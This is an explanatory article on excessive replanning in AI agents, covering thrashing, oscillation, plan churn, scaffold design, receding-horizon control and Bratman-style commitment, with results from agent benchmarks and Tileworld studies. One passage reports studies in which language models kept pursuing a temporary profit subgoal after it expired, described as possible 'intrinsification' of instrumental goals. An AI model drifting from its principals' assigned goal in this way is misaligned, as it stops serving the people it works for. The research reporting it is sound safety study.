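# Excessive replanning in AI agents: thrashing, oscillation and abandoned plans

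## What excessive replanning is and how it arises

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions step by step towards a goal. Most agents today consist of a language model with access to tools, such as a command line or a web browser. Many work from a plan, which is a list of steps that the agent writes early on and revises as results come in. Excessive replanning happens when the agent revises its plan so often or so drastically that the revisions do more harm than good. This usually leads to thrashing, in which the agent spends effort on repeatedly changing its plan and makes little progress on the task.

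AI safety researchers worry more about the opposite failure, in which an agent keeps pursuing a subgoal after it has stopped serving the final goal, the only reason for pursuing it. The obvious fix for each failure tends to cause the other, so researchers disagree about how often an agent should replan. Some would have it replan at every step, and others only when a plan ends or fails. Still others would penalize each change of plan, or train the model to judge when planning is worthwhile.

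### How a scaffold runs a plan

A language model takes in text and returns text. Everything else an agent does depends on the scaffold, the program around the model that prompts it, runs its tool calls, stores its plan and determines when it plans again. Many engineers call it the "harness". *Harness Engineering* (Barbaste, Darrigol and colleagues, 2026), a study of the source code of eleven coding agents, treats the two words as near-synonyms.

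The smallest agent in that study, Mini-SWE-Agent, is roughly 100 lines of Python. It puts a system prompt and the task into a list of messages and sends the list to the model. It then runs any commands in the reply, appends the output to the list and sends the list back. This repeats until the model signals that it has finished or the run hits a limit.

*Phronix* (2026) describes the model as stateless and stochastic: it keeps nothing between calls and samples a new answer each time, so the agent has to reconstruct anything that the harness leaves out of the prompt. A plan therefore lasts only if the scaffold keeps a copy and shows it to the model again. The scaffold built for the experiments in *An Empirical Study of Harness Design for Coding Agents* (Fan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses a reminder on the first turn to request an initial plan, which the model later edits through a tool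 named `update_plan`. The scaffold adds the current plan to the model's input on every later turn but stores it outside the conversation history, so the plan survives when space runs short and the scaffold cuts or summarises old messages.

An agent can easily change a stored plan. The coding agent in *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) writes its plan to a file, asks the user to approve it and turns the approved steps into a to-do list. After that, a single tool call can replace the entire list. Only one task may be in progress at a time, and starting another returns the unfinished one to "todo". Some prompts slightly discourage changes to the plan. In one that *System Optimizations for Cost-Efficient Agent Harnesses* (2026) reproduces, a coding agent may change plans mid-task but is asked to explain why.

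Scaffolds also differ in when they prompt for a plan. *OS Agents* (2025), a survey of agents that operate computers and similar devices, separates agents that plan once and then execute from agents that keep revising the plan as the environment changes. Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) made much the same distinction in *Understanding the planning of LLM agents* and identified a weakness in each approach. If an agent fixes all its subtasks at the start, one bad step can make the whole task fail unless some mechanism adjusts the rest. If it works out subtasks as it goes, it can drift from the original goal over a long run. *Learning When to Plan* (2025) includes an intermediate approach, a prompt that elicits a new plan at fixed intervals.

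### Why re-derive a subgoal at all

An agent re-derives a subgoal when it works out again, from the final goal, what to do next, instead of relying on the subgoal it stored. It does this because a subgoal can outlast its purpose. Suppose an agent has to make a web shop's checkout page load faster and sets itself the subgoal of speeding up a slow database query. If a colleague removes that query from the page, the subgoal is worthless, but it is still at the top of the agent's to-do list. The agent now has a stale plan, one whose steps no longer serve the goal because the situation has changed.

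Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested whether language models stop pursuing a subgoal on time. They put models in charge of a simulated stock portfolio with a final goal, such as cutting the emissions of the companies in it. The instructions told the model to pursue a different goal first, such as profit, until the fund reached a set size. The model had to check the fund's size with a tool and switch back to the final goal once the fund was large enough. All four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, drifted further from the final goal the longer they had pursued the temporary one, though by very different amounts. Arike and colleagues treat this as an early sign of "intrinsification", in which an AI system adopts an instrumental goal as a permanent objective.

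*Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) repeated the exercise with models from 2025, which did better. They consistently recognised when to switch, although some, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, found it harder to act on this. In a tougher version, models took over a run that the older GPT-4o-mini had started, and most of them put new money into the right shares but failed to sell those bought for the expired subgoal. These tests are easier than ordinary work in one respect, because the instructions announce in advance that the subgoal will expire.

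An agent that finds its plan is stale or broken can replan or repair the plan. Replanning means producing a new plan from the current state, with no requirement to keep the old one. Plan repair means changing only the broken part. Tewari (2026), in *When AI Agents Should Repair, Replan, or Abandon*, adds a third option, giving up the goal, and notes that some current scaffolds replan after every disturbance.

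### What goes wrong when plans change too often

The term "excessive replanning" covers several distinct failures, which the checkout example can help distinguish. Suppose the agent can either rewrite the slow query or cache its results so that the query rarely runs, and either strategy would work.

Oscillation is switching back and forth between strategies when nothing relevant has changed. For example, an agent starts work on a cache, drops it to work on a query, then returns to the cache, though no new test result or message bears on the choice. Dropping the cache would be sensible if a test had shown that it served wrong prices.

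Plan churn is a narrower problem in which the agent repeatedly rewrites its next steps for negligible gain, though it may keep the same strategy throughout. For example, it might plan to measure the page before reading the database schema, then reverse the order, then switch back.

Looping means repeating the same short sequence of actions or states without progress, whatever the cause. An agent can therefore also loop because it revises its plan too little. In *The Irrational Machine*, Howard (2025) recalls a drive in the Czech Republic on which the satnav kept selecting a closed motorway. Each time the road signs forced the car off, the satnav sent it back because it did not change its plan when it needed to.

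An agent can also redo finished work, for instance by measuring the page's speed a second time with no edit in between. Frequent replanning gives it more chances to do this, but the underlying fault may be that the prompt does not show which steps are complete, so a new plan includes them again.

Finally, the agent can drop a valid plan. For example, the cache is half built and working when one command times out, and the agent discards the plan instead of rerunning the command. This differs from abandonment in Tewari's sense, where the agent gives up the goal itself.

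### Near-ties, small errors and a fresh choice each time

Oscillation and churn both arise when an agent chooses between two options of nearly equal value and its errors in judging them vary from one judgement to the next. If caching would take 20 steps and rewriting the query 200, no plausible error would reverse the ranking, but if both would take about 20, a small error will. The errors have to vary because a constant bias towards caching would make the agent choose caching every time, even if that were the wrong choice. In language models, sampling causes this variation, and Huang and colleagues point out that its randomness can make plan selection inconsistent.

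Either condition causes harm only if the agent lacks commitment, meaning that it reopens the choice at every step instead of continuing with the plan it adopted. Animals with near-equal needs seem to have something like commitment. *Neural landscape diffusion resolves conflicts between needs across time* reports that mice about as hungry as they were thirsty chose food or water several times in a row before switching to the other, rather than alternating between them. It also reports persistent brain activity that tracked the mice's current goal.

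Howard's paper lists what can happen when a robot without such persistence has to get from a start to a target on a grid of cells with walls. Three of the entries are directly about replanning.

In "action flip-flop", a pure case of oscillation, a blocked cell leaves two routes of equal cost around it. The robot replans at every tick, and small details such as rounding error or the order of items in the planner's queue make the first step "right" on one tick and "up" on the next. In "plan churn", the estimated costs of a few early cells fluctuate by about one per cent, so the planner keeps rewriting the first three or four steps while the total cost of the route hardly changes.

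The "perseveration loop" is a repeating cycle of positions, and Howard shows that it can occur without noise. Suppose a robot must always move to the neighbouring cell with the lowest "fear" value. It starts in cell A, which has a value of 0.1 and neighbours valued 0.3, 0.9 and 0.9, so it moves to cell B, valued 0.3. B's neighbours are A and two cells valued 0.4, so the robot returns to A. It then alternates between A and B forever, because its rule looks only one step ahead and keeps no memory.

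For each pattern Howard proposes a detector, which watches a sliding window of recent ticks, and a remedy.

| Pattern | Signs that trigger the detector | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Action flip-flop | First steps alternate A, B, A, B while the two best plans differ in cost by no more than 1–3% | Keep the previous first step, commit to the next few, and settle exact ties by a fixed rule |
| Plan churn | High replan count and large edits to the early steps, for negligible gain | Require a minimum gain before accepting a new plan, commit to its first steps, and smooth the noisy cost estimates |
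| Perseveration loop | A cycle of two or three positions persists while the distance to the goal barely falls | Forbid the immediate reversal of a move, penalise recent revisits, and commit to a step that leads out |

Howard measures the size of an edit by taking the edit distance between the old and new sequences of steps (the smallest number of insertions, deletions and substitutions that turns one into the other) and dividing it by the length of the plan. For example, if an agent rewrites the plan ABCDE as ACBDE, the edit distance is two (substituting C for B and B for C), so the edit fraction is 2/5. A high fraction means low plan stability, which is how much of the old plan survives in the new one. The fraction doesn't measure whether the edit was worth making. Swapping B and C may be pointless, or it may be essential because B needs the output of C, so the churn detector also requires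 that the gain be negligible.

The minimum gain in the table is the amount by which a new plan must look better than the current one before the agent switches. It is also called a switching margin, or hysteresis. Howard would let the robot abandon a stretch of the plan it has committed to if the next steps look unsafe, if a new observation undermines the plan, or if an alternative beats the current plan by some multiple of the ordinary margin.

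The detectors and remedies are only a design, and there are no figures on how well they work. The grid cases are constructed illustrations, not measurements of language models. The one simulation that Howard reports is about a different problem, a robot that takes long detours around places where it once found poison. Some of the detectors would carry over easily to language models, since a scaffold can count replans, compare successive to-do lists and search its log for cycles, though it would have to recognise that a reworded step is the same step. The near-tie test and the switching margin are harder to transfer because they need a cost for each plan, which a language model's to-do list doesn't include.

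Production scaffolds mostly use a simple form of the loop detector. According to Barbaste and colleagues, Google's Gemini CLI aborts after five identical tool calls, OpenCode asks the user what to do after three, and Pi deliberately has no such check. Counting identical calls would miss an agent that alternates between two strategies but varies its commands slightly each time.

### What indecision costs, and why small errors are not enough

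A small calculation shows how expensive permanent indecision would be. Put an agent on a line with one goal five steps to its left and an equally good one five steps to its right. If it picks a side and commits, it arrives in 5 steps. Now let it toss a coin at every step to choose its direction. Write E(x) for the average number of steps still to come when the agent stands x places from the start. Each toss uses one step and moves the agent one place left or right with equal probability, so

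E(x) = 1 + ½E(x − 1) + ½E(x + 1), with E(5) = E(−5) = 0.

The solution is E(x) = 25 − x². From the starting point, where x is 0, the agent needs 25 steps on average, five times as many as the committed agent. The average is the square of the starting distance to each goal, so it would be 100 steps for goals ten steps away.

Small errors of judgement don't necessarily do this to an agent that replans at every step. The coin-tosser treats the goals as equal wherever it stands, but they are equal only at the start. After one step to the right, the right-hand goal is 4 steps away and the left-hand goal 6, a gap of 2. After another step, the distances are 3 and 7, a gap of 4. When an agent is x steps from the start, the gap is 2x, and the agent will turn round only if its error in comparing the two goals is at least that large.

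If the error always stays below 2 steps, the agent makes one arbitrary choice at the start, never reverses and arrives in 5 steps, even without a commitment rule. If the errors are somewhat larger, so that the agent turns back one time in ten when it is one step from the start and never when it is further away, the average rises to about 5.2 steps, still far below 25.

The argument also holds for longer tasks, where errors can be larger in absolute terms. Suppose each goal is 1,000 steps away and the agent's comparison is off by up to 10 steps, with equal probability in either direction. The agent can waver only within five steps of the start. It takes at most 25 steps on average to leave that stretch, and then has 995 steps left to the goal. The average total is at most 1,020 steps, 2 per cent more than the direct route.

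The same arithmetic is a problem for one of Howard's own cases, in which a robot enters one of two corridors, finds on the next tick that the other looks about one per cent better, and switches. On a ten-step route, one per cent is a tenth of a step, but a single step into one corridor makes the route through the other two steps longer by comparison. Such small changes in the estimates could keep changing the robot's plan if it replans several times before it moves, but they could not make it turn back once it had moved.

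Oscillation therefore lasts only if the errors are as large as the gap between the two strategies, which grows with every step of progress, or if something stops that gap from widening in the agent's own estimates. For a language-model agent, a poor record of its progress would be enough to stop it. The half-built cache puts caching ahead only if the prompt shows that the cache exists. If the scaffold has trimmed that part of the history, the two strategies look equally good again, and the next choice is as close to random as the first one was.

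## The case for replanning at every step

An agent oscillates only if it makes large errors of judgement or has a poor record of its progress. An agent with neither problem can reconsider its plan at every step without oscillating, and it has good reasons to do so.

The main argument for replanning at every step is that the agent works out its subgoals from the final goal each time, so it cannot keep pursuing one that no longer serves that goal. In the checkout example, the agent would stop working on the slow query as soon as a colleague had removed that query from the page. An agent that replans only after a failure could miss the change, because every step of an outdated plan can still succeed. It could rewrite the query, pass all the tests and leave the page as slow as before.

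Frequent review also limits the damage from early mistakes. Suppose a plan has 20 steps, and each has a 5 per cent chance of containing a mistake that ruins the task. An agent that follows the plan to the end succeeds 36 per cent of the time (0.95²⁰). If a review after each step caught and repaired four in five of these mistakes, only 1 per cent of steps would do lasting damage, and the agent would succeed 82 per cent of the time (0.99²⁰). This calculation assumes that the reviews do no harm, which is disputed.

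### Planning ahead but taking one step

Engineers control many machines by replanning at every step. In receding-horizon control, also called model-predictive control, a controller predicts the results of different sequences of actions over a fixed number of future steps, known as the horizon. It picks the sequence with the best predicted result, carries out only the first action, observes what happens and plans again. The controller discards the rest of each plan, but it needs those later steps to judge the first one. *Self-Improving Agents with World Model Predictive Paths* (2026) adapts this cycle to language-model agents.

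In *Replanning in Planar Pushing with Learned Dynamics*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) measured the benefit in a simulation where a controller pushes a T-shaped block into position. The controller completed 33.7 of 64 tasks on average when it planned at every step, and 16.8 when it planned at every fourth step. However, planning at every step used four times as much computation. When the four-step controller used the same amount of computation by running extra rounds of search, it completed 34.2 tasks. When it used the extra computation to consider more candidate plans per round instead, it still completed fewer tasks than the controller that planned at every step.

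Each time it replans, the controller in this experiment includes the rest of the old plan among the candidates, so it can choose that plan again. Zhang and colleagues describe this as common practice. A language model that writes a fresh plan from a prompt has no such safeguard unless the scaffold shows it the old plan.

The best-known equivalent for language models is ReAct, which Yao and colleagues introduced in 2022. At each turn, a ReAct agent writes a reasoning step and makes one tool call, with its full history in view, according to *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026). It reads the result before reasoning again. The agent can therefore change course as often as a receding-horizon controller can, but ReAct doesn't require the model to predict an action's effects several steps ahead.

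### When switching can only help

Sutton, Precup and Singh (1999) proved that, under certain conditions, reviewing its course of action at every step never makes an agent worse off. They call a course of action, such as walking to a particular door, an "option". Each option has rules for where the agent may start it, how to choose actions along the way and when it ends. The agent also has a policy for choosing the next option whenever one ends.

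Suppose the agent is in situation s, partway through option o. Let Q(s, o) be the total reward it can expect if it carries on with o to the end and then follows its policy. Let V(s) be what it can expect if it drops o now and lets the policy choose afresh. The agent interrupts the option if

Q(s, o) < V(s).

V′(s) is the expected reward of an agent that behaves this way. By the interruption theorem, V′(s) ≥ V(s) in every situation, and V′(s) is strictly greater wherever the agent has some chance of an interruption along the way.

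The proof starts with an agent that may interrupt its current option but must complete all later ones. The agent interrupts only when doing so replaces Q(s, o) with a larger V(s), and otherwise does what it would have done anyway, so being allowed to interrupt one option cannot lower its expected return. The same argument applies to each later option in turn, until the agent may interrupt all of them.

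*Improved Switching among Temporally Abstract Actions*, a 1998 paper by Sutton, Singh and colleagues, gives an example in which an agent crosses an open space using seven landmarks, with one option for walking straight to each. The best route that went all the way to each chosen landmark took 600 steps. An agent that used the same values but interrupted its options cut the corners and took 474. The best possible route took 425, so interruption eliminated almost three-quarters of the extra steps.

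Their second example shows that good values can matter more than a readiness to replan. An aircraft had to observe as many sites as possible before its fuel ran low, while clouds came and went. The agent that could interrupt a flight did best, and one that completed every flight to a site came second. A third planner came last. It worked out the best tour on the assumption that the weather would not change and replanned whenever it did, so its plans were always up to date but never allowed for later changes.

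The theorem applies only when the values are correct and V(s) includes every penalty for switching. If an agent must clean up a half-built cache before it can start on the query, the theorem still applies as long as V(s) counts the clean-up. When both conditions hold, the agent has little reason to commit to a plan.

Agents rarely meet the first condition exactly. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) points out that the theorem does not cover an agent that is still learning, because its values are estimates from limited data and its policy keeps changing. A language model's comparison of two plans is also an estimate, and it can change each time. Replanning can still help despite small errors, though. In preliminary experiments with the aircraft, Sutton and colleagues used crudely learned values and got results very close to the original ones.

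Review also took little computation in Sutton and colleagues' setting. They call interruption a "nearly free improvement" because the planner has already computed the values and only has to compare them at each step. A language-model agent has no such stored values, so each review requires generating more text and often another call to the model.

### What a mistaken review costs

Suppose the agent's current plan is worth 10, the alternative is worth 9, and switching reduces the payoff by 2. The agent gets 10 if it stays and 7 if it switches, so a review can't improve on staying, and a mistaken switch loses 3. If the agent ranks the two plans wrongly three times in ten, each review loses 0.3 × 3 = 0.9 on average.

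Even an agent that ranks plans perfectly can end up worse off if it ignores the value lost in switching. If switching loses 2, an agent that leaves a plan worth 9 for one worth 10 ends up with 8.

Reviews pay off when they catch a stale plan. Suppose the current plan has become worthless and the alternative is still worth 7 after the cost of the switch. An agent that is right seven times in ten gains 0.7 × 7 = 4.9 from a review. If q is the chance that the plan is stale at any given review, reviewing is worthwhile on average when

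4.9q > 0.9(1 − q),

which means that q has to exceed about 16 per cent. Few plans go stale that often between one command and the next.

Supporters of frequent replanning can reply that better models make fewer ranking errors. With an error rate of one in twenty, a needless review loses 0.15 and a needed one gains 6.65, so reviewing is worthwhile once q exceeds about 2 per cent. A worthless plan should also be easier to recognise than a slightly inferior one, which would lower both thresholds. Counting the resources each review uses would raise them.

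Some evidence suggests that errors are falling. In *Agent Planning Benchmark*, Sun, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave models partly finished tasks, with the tool results so far, and asked for the next one to three actions. GPT-4o was right 57.6 per cent of the time, GPT-5 77.4 per cent and Gemini 3 Pro 80.1 per cent. Choosing a valid next action is different from ranking two plans, but a model that is bad at one is unlikely to be good at the other.

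Results from the same benchmark complicate this reply. When the models had to write a complete plan before acting, GPT-4o was right 19.5 per cent of the time and GPT-5 74.5 per cent. Planning step by step had an advantage of 38 percentage points for GPT-4o but only 3 for GPT-5, though the advantage was larger for some other recent models, such as 13 points for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Better models may make reviews safer, but they also write first plans that need less correction. This weakens the argument that replanning fixes early mistakes, but not the argument that plans go stale, since events can make even a perfect plan out of date.

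### Short-sighted first steps

In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) trace many failures on long tasks to poor choices in the first few steps. They tested agents on questions that require following a chain of links through a graph of facts. Each question came with a section of the graph that contained a correct path, so missing information could not explain a failure. The main diagnostic tests all used Llama 3.1 8B and varied only how the agent chose its path.

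A "single step" agent took whichever link looked best at that moment. Beam search kept several partial paths but still ranked them by how good each step looked. A lookahead agent simulated a short way down each path before choosing. Wang and colleagues designed the fourth method, FLARE, to combine lookahead with limited commitment.

FLARE works as follows:

1. The language model proposes a small number of possible actions.
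2. The agent simulates sequences that begin with these actions, three steps deep by default.
3. The model compares the simulated sequences and scores them.
4. Each score counts towards every action in its sequence, so a bad outcome at step three lowers the value of the action at step one.
5. The agent takes the first action with the highest value, observes the new state and starts again.

The agent also stores scored sequences and reuses the scores for similar ones. This is meant to save computation, but it should also reduce random variation between reviews.

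Wang and colleagues built traps into the test, in the form of first steps that looked attractive but led nowhere good.

| Measure | FLARE | Lookahead | Beam search | Single step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fell into the trap at the first step | 17.8% | 23.6% | 71.9% | 55.6% |
| Average step at which the first error came | 3.2 | 2.8 | 2.0 | 1.6 |
| Recovered after that error | 29.7% | 22.4% | 11.4% | 5.4% |

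The first step mattered a great deal. When the researchers forced agents to start correctly, the methods performed equally well, and when they forced agents into a trap, every method failed. FLARE raised accuracy on the hardest set of questions from 59.8 per cent for single-step agents to 71.8 per cent, averaged over four models and two agent frameworks. In one framework, Llama 8B with FLARE scored 73.9 per cent, while GPT-4o choosing step by step scored 68.6 per cent.

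These results are stronger evidence for looking ahead than for replanning often. The single-step agent made a fresh choice at every step. It failed because it judged each choice by its immediate appeal and could seldom recover once the consequences appeared.

A separate test on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks, comes closer to isolating the effect of commitment. A ReAct agent succeeded 61.3 per cent of the time. Adding a tree search that looked ahead but committed to its whole plan raised this to 73.5 per cent. FLARE, which committed to only one action before replanning, reached 77.8 per cent. If the two search methods differed only in commitment, lookahead accounts for about 12 points of the improvement and replanning at every step for about 4. An agent trained on the task with reinforcement learning, which Wang and colleagues class as fully committed, did almost as well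 as FLARE at 77.4 per cent.

FLARE also needs to simulate what an action would do, which is easy in a graph of facts but much harder for an agent making changes to a live web shop. The experiments used models from the Llama and GPT-4o families, which are old by the standards of late 2026.

### Fixed plans against updated ones

The most direct evidence from web tasks comes from *Plan-and-Act* (Erdogan, Lee and colleagues, 2025). In its agent, a planner writes high-level steps and an executor turns them into clicks and typing. Both are based on Llama 3.3 70B. The planner writes one plan at the start in the static version, while in the dynamic version it writes a new plan after every action, using the current page and the earlier plans and actions.

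One of their examples is a request to follow the top contributor to a project on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The first plan can only include a step to find that person. Once the executor has opened the list of contributors, the next plan can give the person's name. Replanning lets the agent use information it did not have when it began, and the latest plan also records what it has learned.

On the 165 web tasks in WebArena-Lite, the static version succeeded 43.63 per cent of the time and the dynamic version 53.94 per cent, a difference of 17 tasks. The gain was larger with an executor that had no special training, from 29.63 to 44.24 per cent. More frequent planning may not account for the whole gain, because the dynamic planner also received extra training on examples of replanning. Erdogan and colleagues concede that planning after every action can be slow, and suggest that the executor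 could decide when a new plan is needed.

Zambrano, Marjanović and colleagues (2026), in *Does The Way You Plan Matter?*, found a smaller advantage for replanning at every step on 158 harder web tasks, which agents without a planning step had failed in all 25 attempts. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, an agent that replanned at every step solved 9.5 per cent of the tasks at least once in five runs, against 5.7 per cent for an agent with a fixed list of subgoals. But it repeated its successes less reliably, so 3.7 per cent of its runs succeeded, against 3.0 per cent with the fixed list. With a fixed plan written as a short narrative, about 5.5 per cent of runs succeeded. With GPT-4.1-mini, replanning at every step and fixed lists did equally well.

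A fixed plan is a weak baseline for judging replanning at every step, because an agent that can't revise its plan can't recover from even an obvious failure. In *AEROS* (2026), a simulated robot arm that replanned after every step prepared dumplings successfully in all 100 trials, against 70 with a fixed plan. The planner followed set rules and always gave the same plan for the same situation, so random variation could not make it switch plans. The fixed plan failed about as often as the dumpling wrapper slipped out of line (30 per cent of the time), so an agent that replanned only after a slip would probably have done just as well.

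Two other comparisons with fixed plans show that some revision is much better than none, which few people dispute, but neither tests replanning at every step. *VLCP* (2026) reports that a robot completed about ten times as many tasks when a model could rewrite its control code every 50 control steps during the attempt. *Why Do LLM-based Web Agents Fail?* (2026) found that agents completed substantially more subgoals after a single round of replanning, which took place once the agent had explored the site.

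Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026), in *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, compared step-by-step planning with a stronger alternative, an agent that wrote a full plan and revised it only when a tool call failed. On questions about databases and Wikipedia articles, planning one call at a time brought no consistent gain in accuracy and typically used two to three times as many tokens, the units of text that a model processes. GPT-5-mini scored 91.2 per cent step by step and 90.1 per cent with full plans on one set of questions, and 78.2 and 80.4 per cent on another. The facts in these tasks did not change, so the tests left out the situation that most favours constant review, in which changing facts make a plan out of date. Otani and colleagues accept that step-by-step planning may still be better for exploratory or highly uncertain tasks.

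*STT-Arena* (Hui, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 2026 models on tasks that change partway through. In one, the price of a plane ticket changes after the agent has chosen the cheapest flight. The best model, Claude Opus 4.6, completed 35.39 per cent of the 227 tasks. A main reason models failed was that they kept following a plan the change had made useless, often repeating the same tool call with similar inputs.

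This shows how much damage stale plans do, but it also weakens the case for replanning at every step. The models saw the result of each tool call and could have reconsidered each time, but they kept to the old plan. To benefit from constant review, a scaffold may have to make the model check the current state and work out the next step from the goal. Hui and colleagues trained a small model on examples edited to encourage such checks, better diagnosis of failures and a final check of the result. Compared with training on the unedited examples, this raised its score only from 23.10 to 25.11 per cent, but it cut the average number of tool calls per task from 32.7 to 15.3.

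## The case for holding to a plan until it is finished or fails

Checking a plan before every step takes time, and most checks find nothing wrong. An agent can save that time by following its plan until the plan is finished or fails. It will then sometimes continue with a plan that it would have dropped if it had reconsidered. Supporters of commitment accept this because they expect the time saved to outweigh the missed opportunities.

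### What an agent gains from a settled plan

Much of the argument comes from philosophy. Bratman (1987), in *Intention, Plans, and Practical Reason*, treated an intention as part of a larger plan that shapes what a person thinks about next. His *Planning and the Stability of Intention* gives two reasons why people settle on plans in advance instead of deciding everything when the time comes. Deliberation takes time and other resources, so a person can do only so much of it at the moment of action. People also need to coordinate with each other and with their own later activities.

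His example is a flight home to San Francisco on a Sunday evening. Once he has decided to take it, he only has to work out how to reach the airport. He can't take the afternoon limousine because he is meeting a friend then, which leaves a taxi or a bus after the meeting. He compares those two on speed and cost without reconsidering whether to fly. His spouse can also plan to meet him when he lands.

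A plan like this is partial, because it fixes the goal and leaves some of the steps to be decided later. Partial plans weaken one argument for replanning at every step. In Erdogan and colleagues' GitHub example, an agent with a partial plan could find the top contributor's name, fill it in, and keep the rest of the plan. Some of the benefit they measured from replanning after every action may therefore come from filling in details, which doesn't require a new plan.

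Bratman contrasts his view with that of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who compared an intention to an "interim report". On Davidson's view, an intention reflects what seems best given the agent's current beliefs, and the agent has no general reason to act on it if those beliefs turn out to be wrong. An agent that replans at every step treats its plan in much the same way.

Bratman objects that reconsidering takes time, and the agent may also have to recheck other plans it has arranged around the intention. Suppose someone arrives at a theatre and finds that the tickets cost more than expected. If they reconsider and still choose the theatre, they have wasted their time. If they find that a concert would be better, reconsidering was worthwhile only if the improvement outweighs the effort of working this out. People usually can't tell which of these cases they are in until they have done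 the thinking. Bratman says that they mostly rely on habits instead, and he judges a habit by its long-run results.

Holding to plans also helps with coordination. People are more willing to arrange lunch with someone who rarely reconsiders such plans, and an author can more easily justify the early sacrifices a book requires if they expect to finish it. Similarly, when an agent working on part of a web shop adds a cache, its colleagues can build on it only if they expect it to be there next week.

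### Filtering out options that conflict with the plan

Bratman, Israel and Pollack (1988), in *Plans and Resource-Bounded Practical Reasoning*, turned this theory into an outline design for an AI agent. The agent finds options by reasoning about how to carry out its existing plans and by noticing changes in its surroundings. A "compatibility filter" removes any option that conflicts with those plans. The agent then weighs up the remaining options and adds the best to its plans. The filter saves effort only if it takes much less computation than weighing up options, so it might just check whether two activities overlap in time and place.

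A second mechanism, the "filter override", runs alongside the filter and sets the conditions under which the agent should consider an option even though it conflicts with the plan. When an option meets one of these conditions, the agent reconsiders the relevant part of its plan and compares it with the new option. It may still keep the original plan.

In the checkout example, suppose the agent has committed to caching. Compressing the page's images is compatible with that plan, so the agent can consider it. Rewriting the query is a rival strategy, so the filter removes it however often the model generates it. This stops the agent from oscillating between the two. If a test shows that the cache serves wrong prices, the override can let the agent consider rewriting the query again.

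Bratman and colleagues illustrate the design with Rosie, a robot that sets out to fix a computer terminal by replacing its display tube and brings a new one. They call her cautious if she reconsiders this plan when a conflicting option comes up, and bold if she doesn't.

| What Rosie finds | What she does | Does it pay? |
|---|---|---|
| The contrast is turned off | Reconsiders and turns it up | Yes, this is far cheaper than a new tube |
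| The old tube is repairable, and repair is slightly better | Reconsiders and repairs it | No, the decision costs more than it gains |
| The old tube is repairable but likely to fail again soon | Reconsiders and replaces it as planned | No, she ends up with the same plan |
| A spare tube, worse than the one she brought | Ignores it | Yes |
| A spare tube, slightly better and easy to assess | Ignores it | No, she misses a cheap improvement |
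| A spare tube, slightly better, but assessing it would hold up important work | Ignores it | Yes |

No override can get every such case right, because Rosie can't know for certain whether reconsidering would improve the plan without doing it. If her designers make the override less sensitive, she will waste less time deliberating but miss more improvements. The right setting depends on the stakes. If tubes are very expensive, Rosie should probably think again whenever she learns of an alternative to replacing one. Bratman and colleagues suggest in a footnote that an agent might eventually adjust its own thresholds, which anticipates later attempts to calculate or learn when to replan.

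### Bold and cautious agents in Tileworld

*Introducing the Tileworld* (Pollack and Ringuette, 1990) describes a simulated world for testing such designs. An agent moves around a grid, steering around obstacles and pushing tiles into holes to earn points. Holes appear and disappear while the agent thinks, so if it deliberates for too long, the hole it is considering can disappear before it acts.

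Cariani, in *Intention Reconsideration in Artificial Agents*, sets out the rule for their override. The agent reconsiders if a new hole is worth more than its current target by over v points, where v is a number that the researcher chooses. In the more sophisticated of two versions, it then compares the holes by dividing each one's points by the travel involved:

value = points ÷ (distance from agent to hole + 2 × distance from hole to each tile needed)

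Suppose v is 2 and the agent is heading for a 6-point hole four squares away, which needs one tile that lies two squares from the hole. The hole's value is 6/(4 + 4) = 0.75. A 9-point hole now appears ten squares away, with its tile four squares from it, and its value is 9/(10 + 8) = 0.5. The 3-point difference exceeds v and triggers the override, but after comparing the values, the agent keeps its original target. The test takes little computation because it ignores distance, but for the same reason it sometimes makes the agent reconsider its choice needlessly.

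Kinny and Georgeff (1991), in *Commitment and Effectiveness of Situated Agents*, compared agents that kept to their plans for different lengths of time. They used a simpler Tileworld, which Simari and Parsons later adopted in *On Approximating the Best Decision for an Autonomous Agent*. It had no tiles, so an agent scored by walking to a hole. The agent knew where all the holes were and planned a route to one at a time. Bold agents finished each plan before making another, cautious agents reconsidered after every action, and a group in between reconsidered at fixed intervals. Kinny and Georgeff measured each agent's effectiveness, its score as a share of the highest possible score.

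According to Cariani's summary of the results, bold agents did better when the world changed slowly, because they wasted no time reconsidering decisions, and cautious agents did best when it changed very fast.

Planning time also matters. Suppose the target is ten steps away and disappears during one trip in five, on average when the agent is halfway there. A bold agent then walks the last five steps for nothing, which wastes an average of one step per trip. A cautious agent notices at once, but it plans before every step. That adds nine rounds of planning to a complete trip and four to an interrupted one, or eight on average. Caution therefore saves time only if a round of planning takes less than an eighth as long as a step.

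If the target disappears in four trips out of five, the bold agent wastes four steps per trip and the cautious agent adds five rounds of planning. Caution now saves time if a round of planning takes less than four-fifths as long as a step. The calculation leaves out the chance that a better hole will appear on the way, which would further favour caution. Even so, a language-model agent that writes a full plan before every short command would often exceed that limit, because generating the plan can take longer than running the command.

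An agent that replanned only when its target disappeared would avoid both the wasted steps and the extra planning, if it could check on the target with little effort. Cariani similarly criticizes the policies that Kinny and Georgeff compared because they depend on how much time has passed rather than on whether anything relevant has changed. He also thinks an agent that never reconsiders would be better described as "stubborn" than "bold".

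### Where commitment helped most

In *Filtering as a Reasoning-Control Strategy*, Pollack repeated the comparison in a richer Tileworld. The original gave agents very little to deliberate about, so she added fuel that they had to replenish, stockpiles to build, and extra points for matching a tile's shape to a hole's. She tested 14 levels of commitment in worlds with 11 rates of change, and ran 51 trials of 80,000 clock ticks for each combination. The agents ranged from the most committed, which seldom reconsidered before completing its plan, to the least committed, which stopped to weigh every change it noticed.

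The most committed agent scored higher on average at every rate of change, though Pollack describes the difference as "not enormous". She tested the difference with a t statistic, which compares the gap between two averages with the random variation among trials.

| Rate of change | t statistic | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (slowest) | 1.1 | No |
| 5 | 3.1 | Yes |
| 10 | 5.7 | Yes |
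| 20 | 7.0 | Yes |
| 40 | 3.2 | Yes |
| 60 (fastest) | 0.7 | No |

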